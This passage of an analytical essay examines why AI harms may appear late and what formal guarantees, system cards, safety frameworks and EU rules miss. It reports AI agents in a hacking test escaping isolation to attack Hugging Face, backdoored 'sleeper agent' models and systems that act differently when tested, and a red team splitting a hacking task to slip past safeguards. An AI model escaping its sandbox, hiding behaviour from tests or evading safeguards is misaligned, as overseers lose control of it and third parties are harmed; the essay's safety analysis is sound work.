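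Such responses can also lengthen the delay. A firm that covers its shortage by bringing back retired staff may take several more years to notice that it has trained nobody to replace them.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They point out that the internet made new kinds of attack possible, such as worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. Companies responded with safer browsers, better patching and payments to people who reported flaws. But they also say that worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Institutions don't always adapt, even to well-known problems. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology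 despite the enormous costs.

Human responses affect the timing of chemical harms too, as the slow search for what was killing India's vultures showed. So we shouldn't expect an AI harm to take decades just because asbestos does. It could take much less time or much more, depending on who is looking for it and what they do when they find it.

### Restricting AI can restrict speech

Bogen also cautions that generative AI systems produce information, so limiting their use raises questions of free expression that don't arise with industrial chemicals. For example, a ban on chatbots that discuss relationships would take away conversations that many people want to have.

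Kapoor and Narayanan describe two earlier US attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, but court rulings and executive action later rolled those limits back, and encryption now protects online banking.

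This is a good objection to some remedies, but it is not evidence that AI is harmless. It is also much weaker against measuring long-term effects than against banning a product. Bogen suggests learning from toxic torts, which are lawsuits over injuries from hazardous substances. Courts in these cases have had to decide who must prove what when the cause of an illness is uncertain. Compensation restricts speech less directly than a ban, although the threat of large payments could make developers overcautious.

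### Immediate harm and deliberate delay

Some AI harms happen too fast for the comparison to be useful. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. Stronger isolation might have made this test safer, but years of follow-up would not have.

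Other harms could be delayed by design. An AI system might behave well until a certain date, or while its inputs suggest that somebody is testing it, and then behave differently. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to change their behaviour according to the year given in the prompt, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the change. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the grade for this kind of delay is "laboratory-only".

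An AI system may be able to distinguish a test from real use and hold back a harmful behavior until the test is over, which a chemical cannot do. Even a slow-release tablet, which is designed to delay its effect, dissolves in much the same way in a trial as it does at home. The three-in-a-hundred limit from a one-year drug trial depends on this consistency, since it applies to later patients only if they react as the trial's patients did. If an AI system can distinguish a test from real use, even a million successful tests may put no limit on how often it fails in real use.

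Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. A switch that depends only on the date is easier to find because testers can change the date, but they have to think to try it.

### Social media and feedback

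The social media feeds that Li and colleagues compare with conversational AI change in response to their users, whereas a pill does not change in response to the patient. What people see affects what they choose next, and the service uses those choices to decide what to show them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again.

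They hypothesize that conversational AI could tighten this loop, because it can tailor each reply to one person, remember earlier conversations, and advise that person on work, shopping and relationships.

Feedback can change the length of the delay. Suppose the damage from each use is a fixed amount d₀ plus a fraction g of the damage already there. The earlier equation becomes

D(t+1) = (1 − r + g)D(t) + d₀

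The table uses a repair rate of 2%, sets d₀ to 1, and assumes as before that harm occurs at 60 units.

| Strength of feedback (g) | Ceiling | Use at which damage reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Never |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.02 | None | 60 |
| 0.03 | None | 48 |

Feedback of 0.01 has the same effect as halving the repair rate. Once feedback is stronger than repair, each use adds more to the total than the last, whereas without feedback each adds less. Researchers can look for this difference. The late rise in separation distress in Kirk's trial would fit strong feedback, but the approaching end of the trial explains it more simply.

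A better test would randomly assign people to use the same chatbot with its memory on or off. If the social media comparison holds, any harm should develop faster with memory on. The comparison with a fixed chemical dose gives no reason to expect a difference.

A chatbot that argues more may not undo the effects of one that agrees too much. Li and colleagues cite social media research as a reason not to assume that seeing an opposing view helps. They also note that many people can inspect a public post, but usually only the user and the company can see a private conversation. So harm from chatbots may take longer to discover than harm from public posts.

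### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", describes the essay's four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to make use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use factory electrification as an analogy. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large improvements came after they rearranged their factories around many small motors.

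On this view, some AI harms appear late because their cause begins long after the system is bought. Exposure to a drug begins with the first dose, but a hospital can own an AI system for years before it changes how it trains doctors. If hospitals make that change at a steady rate over twenty years, and the harm appears ten years after each change, the first hospitals will see it in year 10 and the last in year 30, even if every hospital bought the system at the start.

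Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that the speed of adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change. But a product can sometimes change behaviour very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. When GPT-5 began selecting such models automatically, their use rose sharply.

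Narayanan and Kapoor also expect misuse to cause harm sooner than changes in employment do, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. The comparison with chemicals gives no reason to expect that difference.

They are sceptical that social effects can be predicted at all. AI companions and "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen during conversations with a chatbot, surprised most observers, but the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened when they wrote in 2025. They add that people had expected mental health problems by analogy with social media, but that predicting which problems will emerge is much harder. This is a fair warning about any list of delay mechanisms, though a list can still help researchers decide what to measure and for how long.

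*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that it will follow the path of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

Researchers could test the three comparisons against one another. Suppose endoscopists at many hospitals get worse at working without AI. If the chemical comparison fits best, the decline should depend mainly on how much each doctor has used AI. If the social media comparison fits best, the decline should be greater with systems that adapt to the individual doctor. If the electricity comparison fits best, the decline should appear mainly after a hospital reorganises its training and staffing, regardless of when it bought the system.

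## What formal safety guarantees miss

Comparing hospitals in this way would take years. For a formal guarantee, a verifier can work through ten years of a system's use in an afternoon if the world model is good enough, but the proof can be correct and still leave out the harm.

### Four causes of blindness

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI often suggest using it to balance electricity grids. An AI system might take over this work from human operators with a proof that it will never overload a power line. Even if the proof is valid, it could fail to cover a serious harm for any of four reasons.

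The proof may cover too short a period. Suppose it covers one day, but the system runs the transformers slightly hotter than human operators did. The heat slowly ages their insulation, and they start to fail in year 15.

A world model may omit the variable through which the harm occurs. If it includes the load on each power line but not the condition of the insulation, it won't predict insulation failures, however many years it covers.

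The model behind a safety guarantee may leave out the victims. It might cover only one country's power grid, while the AI controller keeps that grid steady by passing sudden swings in demand to the country next door. It might also leave out later AI systems, such as a new controller that the company trains on this one's decisions.

Finally, the proof may assume that the fallback will keep working as well as it did at first. It relies on human operators taking over within ten minutes. They could do that when the company installed the system, but after eight years of watching a screen, they may need an hour.

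Extending the proof from a day to 50 years reveals the ageing transformers only if the model includes a variable for their insulation. Otherwise, the modelled transformers are still as good as new in year 50. The extension doesn't address the other causes, because the model still leaves out the neighbouring country and still treats the operators as able to take over in ten minutes.

In their formal definition, Dalrymple and colleagues write π for the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), m for the world model and ψ for the safety specification. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), a score between 0 and 1, using nothing else. If two real power grids correspond to the same m, they get the same score, even if the transformers catch fire in one of them.

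The world model in this definition takes the current state and the AI's latest action, and returns the possible next states. It has no separate record of the past, so the calculation omits anything that builds up over time unless the state includes it.

The framework requires the world model to include every relevant future effect, but such gaps can still occur because a verifier can't check whether someone has forgotten a variable.

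### Proofs for a fixed period and for all time

The simplest guarantee is a proof over a finite horizon. It establishes that, according to the world model, the system will meet its specification for a given number of steps. The equation for damage and repair from the section on repeated use shows what this can miss. With 1 unit of damage per step and 1% repair, it becomes:

D(t+1) = 0.99D(t) + 1

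Damage starts at zero and passes the harmful level of 60 at step 92. A proof that damage stays below 60 for the first 91 steps is correct but doesn't show that it will pass 60 at the next step.

A proof that covers a finite number of steps misses cumulative harm if the limit is reached only after those steps. It misses harm from dependence because the AI is running at every step the proof covers, and this harm appears only when the AI stops. A proof that ends at shutdown also misses whatever persists afterwards. A proof can also miss harm to later AI models, or harm through a shared medium, because the harm takes too long or falls outside the proof's formal model.

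An invariant is a property that holds at every step, however long the system runs. To prove one, the verifier shows that the property is true at the start and that if it is true at one step, it is also true at the next. If 2% of the damage heals at each step instead of 1%, "damage is at most 60" is an invariant. Damage starts at 0, and from any value up to 60, the next value is at most 0.98 × 60 + 1 = 59.8.

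With 1% repair, the same proof fails, because 0.99 × 60 + 1 = 60.4, which is more than 60. A failed proof is only a warning, since damage might never reach 60. In this case it does, after 92 steps, and the failed proof gives reason for concern without the need to simulate them.

Uncertainty about the repair rate makes the guarantee harder to get, as it should. If researchers know only that the rate lies between 1.5% and 2.5%, the invariant has to hold for every rate in that range. It fails at 1.5%, where damage passes 60 at step 153, so the verifier can't give the guarantee.

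Invariants are the best formal answer to latency, but they hold for "all time" only as long as the world model is right. When use stops, the added damage in the equation becomes zero and D falls, so a verifier would classify withdrawing the AI as always safe. But for a user who has become dependent, the harm begins at withdrawal. The proof would be misleading about dependence because the model treats it as nonexistent.

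### Small modelling errors over many steps

Nobody expects a world model to be exactly right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for errors. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.01 and n is 20, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The table shows how quickly the value falls over longer horizons.

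| Steps covered | Lowest probability of meeting the specification, if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 365 | 3% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the model may be wrong at some step without the system breaking its specification. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the system fails 18% of the time. But the proof guarantees only the lower bound. To keep that bound at 99% for a year of daily steps, the daily chance of an error must be no more than about 1 in 36,000. For 20 years, it must be no more than about 1 in 730,000.

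Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the chance of an error stays below ε whatever happened at earlier steps. Delayed harm can easily break this condition. Suppose the world model leaves out the damage D and predicts that users will be fine. Its predictions are correct for 91 steps, so anyone who estimates ε from experience will get a figure close to zero. At step 92 the user is harmed, along with everyone else who started on the same day and used the system at the same rate. The bound is useful for occasional, scattered errors, but a missing variable can produce one large error that arrives late.

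### A limit on the risk of each action

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote the framework, is working on a guarantee that applies while the system is running. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, which he and his co-authors published in 2024, describes the theory behind it. Before each action, a guardrail would calculate an upper bound on the probability that the action violates the specification in the current situation, and would reject the action if the bound is too high.

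Several hypotheses may explain the past equally well but imply different futures, so the method looks for one that is cautious but still plausible. As a simplified example, suppose one hypothesis has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% risk of harm. A second has an 8% probability and implies a 5% risk, and a third has a 2% probability and implies a 60% risk. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 1.7%. A guardrail that ignored hypotheses with a probability below 5% and used the highest risk among the rest would put the risk at 5%. This protects people if the second hypothesis is true, but not if the third is.

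Bengio and his co-authors derived bounds both for data from an unchanging source and for the more realistic case where the source can change. Their simulations agreed with the theory, but only in toy settings where they could calculate the probabilities exactly. The open problems he lists include keeping the guardrail from greatly overestimating harm and making sure an AI agent doesn't learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

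Even a perfect guardrail could miss cumulative harm. If it accepts any action with a risk below 1 in 10,000, and the system takes 10,000 independent actions close to that limit, there is about a 63% chance of at least one violation. Harm can also build up from actions that are harmless on their own, as when each conversation adds one unit of damage. The guardrail can reject the 92nd conversation if its inputs include the running total, but otherwise it cannot distinguish that conversation from the first.

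Formal guarantees miss harms that build up slowly through the environment for a similar reason, since one more private answer from a chatbot makes no measurable difference to public knowledge. Dependence is harder to handle because a guardrail treats rejecting an action as the safe choice, but a refusal can harm someone who can no longer manage without the AI, much as withdrawal harms someone dependent on a drug.

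Formal safety guarantees are better suited to harms that persist. Publishing a model's weights is a single action with lasting effects, so a guardrail could reject it in advance if the specification covers those effects. Harm to later models is harder to prevent this way, because the developer may not decide to train on a model's outputs until long after the guardrail has approved them.

### Checking again every 30 steps

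Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for fixed periods, which keeps each proof short. Each proof establishes that the system will meet its specification until the next check. Whether the checks catch cumulative harm depends on what the verifier assumes at the start of each period.

The table applies this to the damage equation with 1% repair and a limit of 60. One verifier resets damage to zero at the start of every 30-step window, and the other carries the total forward.

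| Steps | Damage at the end, if reset | Damage at the end, if carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 31–60 | 26.0 | 45.3 |
| 61–90 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| 91–120 | 26.0 | 70.1 |

The verifier that resets damage each window never finds more than 26 units, so it approves every window, and the user's accumulated damage passes the limit at step 92. The verifier that carries damage forward also approves the first three windows. At step 90 it finds 59.5 units, calculates that the fourth window would end at about 70, and rejects that window.

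The 30-step proofs are valid, and only their starting points are wrong. This mistake would be easy to make with AI because developers replace their models so often. Users still carry the damage from months of talking to the previous model, but starting from zero may seem natural because the new model has harmed nobody on its first day.

A refusal can also cause harm. If users have become dependent by step 90, stopping the system protects them from further damage but exposes them to withdrawal. Formal guarantees also miss persistent harm and harm to later models, because stopping the system doesn't undo them.

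### A backup that has to work

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, describes another way to keep proofs short in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The black-box simplex design combines an advanced controller, such as a powerful AI system, with a simpler, more conservative baseline controller. The verifier has to prove only that the system stays in a region from which the baseline controller could bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller is always safe.

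This requires looking only a few steps ahead. If the advanced controller would take the system out of the recoverable region after two more steps, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

The design deals well with irreversible harm, because a state that nobody can undo is outside the recoverable region by definition. But the calculation of that region depends on how good the backup is. Suppose the human operators of the electricity grid can recover from a shortfall of up to 10 units, and the AI never lets the shortfall exceed 8. If the operators' ability declines by 5% a year without practice, after five years they can recover from only 7.7 units. The AI may then be running the grid in a state that the proof wrongly counts as recoverable.

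A computer program is a safer backup in this respect because disuse doesn't degrade it, but the grid may still change until the program no longer suits it. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this problem by having the backup assume less about its surroundings than the main system does.

The next table shows what each guarantee needs before it can detect each mechanism. Without it, the guarantee is blind to that harm.

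| Guarantee | Cumulative exposure | Dependence | Later model generations | Persistence | Slow environmental pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a finite horizon | Damage in the model, and a limit within the horizon | A withdrawal within the horizon | Successors in the model, trained within the horizon | A horizon that continues after shutdown | The medium in the model, and an effect within the horizon |
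| Invariant for all time | Damage in the model | Withdrawal and its effects in the model | Successors in the model | The residue in the model after shutdown | The medium in the model |
| Risk bound on each action | The running total as an input | Harm from refusing to act | Later training counted as an effect | Lasting effects in the specification | The combined effect of many actions |
| Fixed period with re-verification | Damage carried forward | Harm from a failed check | Comparison with the original model | The residue tracked after shutdown | The state of the medium carried forward |
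| Recovery by a backup | Damage in the model, and a backup that can limit it | A backup whose skill is tested or modelled | Successors in the model | Irreversible effects in the model | The medium in the model |

### The dispute over short horizons

Some critics think long-range proofs about the physical world are unattainable. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that researchers will at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour, over short periods. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that it would land. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

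Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a new virus harmless. He thinks a proof would require simulating the virus's effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind modeled a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. It may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, whatever its precise value. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it get into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anybody, and there is no need to simulate the body. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

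Checking an early step can guard against a delayed harm if every route to that harm passes through the step. For example, some viruses cause cancer decades after infection, but they have to enter a cell first, so a check on entry also covers the later cancer. For the harms of downloadable models, publishing the weights is such a step. The gradual loss of a skill has no obvious equivalent, since no single day of AI use is decisive.

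Ammann accepts that it is an open question how far ahead anyone can verify a system. She argues that short horizons would not greatly reduce the value of the guarantees, because developers can re-verify their systems or use a backup. Whether this holds depends on the harm. Short proofs are enough if each check includes the damage carried over from the last one and the backup still works, but even frequent checks aren't enough if the model leaves out the damage.

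Time limits also came up in an online discussion of the framework. A critic worried that an AI system with strict safety requirements might lock the world into whichever path looked least harmful. As a fail-safe, a supporter proposed time-bounded utility functions, which assign no value to anything after a set date. If that date were the end of 2040, controlling events in 2041 would add nothing to the system's utility. The critic asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about outcomes after that date.

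If a cut-off at step 90 applied to both the system's goals and its safety specification, the system would have no reason to avoid passing 60 units of damage at step 92. Developers could instead put a time limit on the system's goals but not on the harms it must avoid. That would remove much of the incentive for lock-in, but the verifier would again have to prove something about the distant future.

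Ammann considers the approach best for areas with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally defining safety seems intractable. It is also less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people, unless their behaviour averages out in large groups. The approach is therefore a poor fit for emotional reliance, entrenched false beliefs and most of the other harms that repeated conversation might cause.

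### What ARIA's programme now covers

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. An AI "gatekeeper" would check that another AI system stayed within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted guarantees that would hold for every plausible starting condition of the system's surroundings, not just for a sample of test questions. The programme was to demonstrate these guarantees in at least one practical area, such as balancing a grid or managing a supply chain.

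The plan has since changed because, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that AI agents can use to produce formal proofs. The current programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, concentrates on these tools and on cybersecurity, and includes £22 million for eight projects on proving that software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations, though the first-round projects will finish. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme ends in late 2027.

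Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because software suits formal proof unusually well. A proof that a program never reads outside its allotted memory stays valid as long as the program doesn't change and the hardware behaves as assumed. But the change postpones work on grids and supply chains, where researchers would have to deal with ageing equipment and operators who are out of practice.

Ammann still lists such systems as later targets. For some of them, she envisages certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together, which is better than certifying only the main controller and assuming the backup works. She also asks whether institutions can adopt this technology without people losing the means to keep those institutions working in human interests. This is close to the concern behind gradual disempowerment, and the programme treats it as a question for social scientists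 as well as mathematicians.

### Repairs and their costs

Formal methods could cover many more delayed harms than they do now, but each fix has a drawback, and most are so far supported only by reasoning.

The most direct fix is to add damage to the world model and carry it from one check to the next. This requires a way to measure the damage and a cautious estimate of how fast it heals. Without a measured healing rate for chatbot users, the only safe assumption is that nothing heals, so the verifier would have to approve 59 uses and then refuse the user permanently. Tracking each user's state of mind would also require storing intimate information, which creates a new privacy risk.

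In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes updating both the world model and the guarantee while the system runs. In one example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified. If safety margins shrink elsewhere in the warehouse, the verifier can reject risky changes to the robot's behaviour or request more data.

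This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that some of the methods it builds on need a lot of data and don't yet scale. The approach works best when errors become visible quickly. A robot may encounter a forklift within days, but a harm that takes 20 years to appear won't show up in recent data unless someone has found an early sign of it.

An exposure budget limits total use instead of judging each use separately. In the example with 1% repair, damage never exceeds the limit of 60 if each step adds at most 0.6 units, because 0.99 × 60 + 0.6 = 60. If damage is proportional to use, people have to give up 40% of their use, along with any benefit it gave them. They may also turn to other chatbots. Someone who uses two, each limited to 0.6 units a step, accumulates 1.2 units a step and passes the limit at step 69. The budget works only if companies share information about their users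 or users track their own total.

To protect later models, a guarantee could include conditions on any successor that the developer trains on the system's outputs. These conditions should compare each successor with the original model, not just with the one before it. In the chain of bell curves that loses 1% of its variance in each generation, every generation would pass a rule that allows a 2% loss from one model to the next, but the eleventh would fail a rule that requires at least 90% of the original variance. The developer has to keep the original data for comparison, and has little control over outsiders who train on the outputs. The conditions would also need a separate test for traits that pass through unrelated numbers, because a measure of variety would not detect them.

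A specification that rules out dependence has to compare different possible histories. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifications can include hyperproperties, which are conditions on a set of possible histories taken together. One such condition could be that people who stop using the AI do no worse than similar people who never started. To check this, the verifier needs a good model of people who never started, but few such people may be left to study once the AI is widely used.

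Whether an AI system counts as harmful can also depend on the baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a preliminary definition in which an event harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors using AI did worse than they had before its introduction, but better than they later did without it. Using the AI counts as harmful if the default is their original performance, assuming the AI caused the decline, but as beneficial if the default is their current performance without it. The specification should therefore set the default before anyone starts using the system.

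A specification to prevent harm through a shared medium has to cover the whole population. For example, it might require a country to keep a minimum number of engineers who can run the grid without AI. This is more practical than predicting what each engineer will do, because large groups are often easier to model than individuals. But no developer can guarantee the result alone, because it depends on every company that hires engineers. A regulator would have to divide the permitted decline in the number of these engineers among the companies, as governments do with pollution permits, and the companies would argue about their shares.

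Testing the fallback is the least mathematical of these repairs and probably the most useful. The company switches the AI off at planned times, measures how well the backup does, and replaces the proof's original assumption with the result. Service is worse during the tests. If AI raises detection in colonoscopy by eight percentage points, as in the trials that Zhou cites, doing one colonoscopy in 20 without it lowers the average by 0.4 points but gives the doctors some practice.

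The tests also have to continue. One hundred successful drills give reasonable assurance that a backup fails less than 3% of the time, by the same calculation as for the hundred patients in a one-year drug trial. But if the operators' skill is fading, drills from three years ago don't show how reliable the backup is now. Drills on a real grid could cause blackouts, so a company may prefer a simulator, in which case the result depends on how well the simulator represents the grid.

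## What pre-release tests, company frameworks and monitoring rules miss

Companies that sell chatbots publish system cards instead of offering formal guarantees. The cards describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests the company ran before release. Anthropic publishes one with each model and a broader risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

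### What a system card measures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers help with weapons, hacking, AI research, misaligned behaviour, harmful requests, child safety, mental health and elections. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on child safety and mental health. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

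Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains how the longer conversations work. Policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's goals and the tactics they will try. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

The table shows what several of Anthropic's tests could register. The expert exercises are from the testing of a newer model, Mythos 5.2.

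| Test | Who takes part | Length | Delayed harm it could register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Nobody: written prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages | One reply | None |
| Longer conversations | Users played by a model | One conversation | A tendency to give way, which could add to cumulative harm |
| Attacks on the hacking safeguards | Professional testers and automated attackers | About 74 hours for one team | None |
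| Expert exercises | Human participants | 16 hours | Unlearned skill, if participants then worked without the model |
| Comparison with earlier models | Successive Claude models | The same tests repeated | Traits passed to later models, if a test looks for them |

In the longer conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. This is relevant to cumulative harm because a model that gives way over 20 messages might also do so over 20 days. But a simulated user can't become entrenched in a belief or lose friends, so the test can measure only what the model contributes to the harm.

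Anthropic has come closer to testing an accumulated effect by restarting real conversations in which people had described mental health struggles or thoughts of self-harm. The tested model takes over after the conversation has already gone wrong and has to change course. This is a good way to test whether a model can recover, but it doesn't measure whether the person recovers. The conversations came from people who had pressed a feedback button, so they may leave out harmful conversations that the person was happy with.

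A team from Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's safeguards in ten sessions by splitting a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's rules allowed. Four sessions produced a working attack, though the team needed a weaker model to supply the critical steps. This harm is not delayed, but checking each request separately would miss it, as it would miss slow damage, because each step looks harmless on its own.

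Some pre-release tests include human participants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on their system card, quotes a description of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a biology or rare-earths problem with the model's help. Thirteen of the 16 biology participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Anthropic could ask the same people to attempt a similar problem without the model a week later, and compare them with people who had worked on the first problem unaided. This would test, at little extra cost, whether using the model had kept participants from learning skills they would otherwise have gained. It would provide almost no evidence about the loss of existing skills, because 16 hours is too short.

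System cards can reveal harm passed between models more easily than harm from the other delay mechanisms, because developers test each new model directly. Anthropic also re-scores older models on its current tests, which makes gradual changes easier to see. On single harmful requests without added safety instructions, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.9% of the time, Opus 5 96.3% and Fable 5.1 94.7%. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's drop to conversations about illegal drugs, and nothing suggests that training on earlier models' output caused it.

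Pre-release tests mostly cannot detect slow environmental harm. For example, a model's effect on junior hiring depends on how many firms adopt it and what they do next.

### Thresholds for severe harm

AI companies also list dangerous capabilities in their frameworks and promise stronger safeguards when a model acquires them. Anthropic has one threshold for a model that could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for novel weapons. Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reports that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

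The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for tracking, a risk must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework therefore excludes harms that build slowly and can still be remedied, even if they affect millions of people. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this criterion may change.

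That criterion sensibly reserves the power to stop a release for harms that can't be corrected afterward. A company can correct a slow, reversible harm after release, but only if someone is looking for it, and a capability threshold doesn't require anyone to look.

Two companies have thresholds for manipulation. Google DeepMind added one to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over a series of interactions. Anthropic tests whether a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. With its safety training reduced, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. This test is about an operator who sets out to deceive the public, but a user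 could come to the same harm without anybody planning it, by gradually adopting a chatbot's opinions because it is pleasant and always available.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. On a set of difficult conversations, the company scored an updated GPT-5 as complying with its policy 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. This is useful progress, but the score measures only the model's replies. A chatbot could score well by encouraging users to see their friends, even if they still spent most of their evenings talking to it.

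### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its main section argues in eight numbered claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that any severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered. The argument treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is helpful for harms that persist.

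The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the right dangers. A safety case is most vulnerable to delayed harm at this claim because the claim, like a formal proof, depends on somebody having thought of the right variables.

A safety case could nevertheless deal with delayed harm better than a test can, because its writer may use any kind of evidence and can state what would overturn the conclusion. Suppose a hospital claims that patients will be no worse off after five years of AI-assisted colonoscopy. The case could rest on three conditions:

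- doctors find more growths with AI than they did before they had it
- their detection rate without AI stays within two percentage points of the old rate
- the hospital keeps enough trained staff to work through an outage

The hospital can measure each condition, and each measurement can have an expiry date. If detection without the AI falls by six percentage points, as it did in Poland, the case fails even if the AI works as before.

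### What European law requires after release

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. Their providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and must report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

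- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider normally has at most 15 days to report after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, which have their own monitoring rules in the meantime.

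Under EU rules, having millions of daily users doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports and counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code.

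These rules make someone responsible for monitoring, which a system card does not. But the monitoring they require is tied to the lifetime of each system. If a student uses three AI tutors for a year each, the student has three years of exposure, and no single provider has to look at more than one of those years.

### Why incident reports miss slow harm

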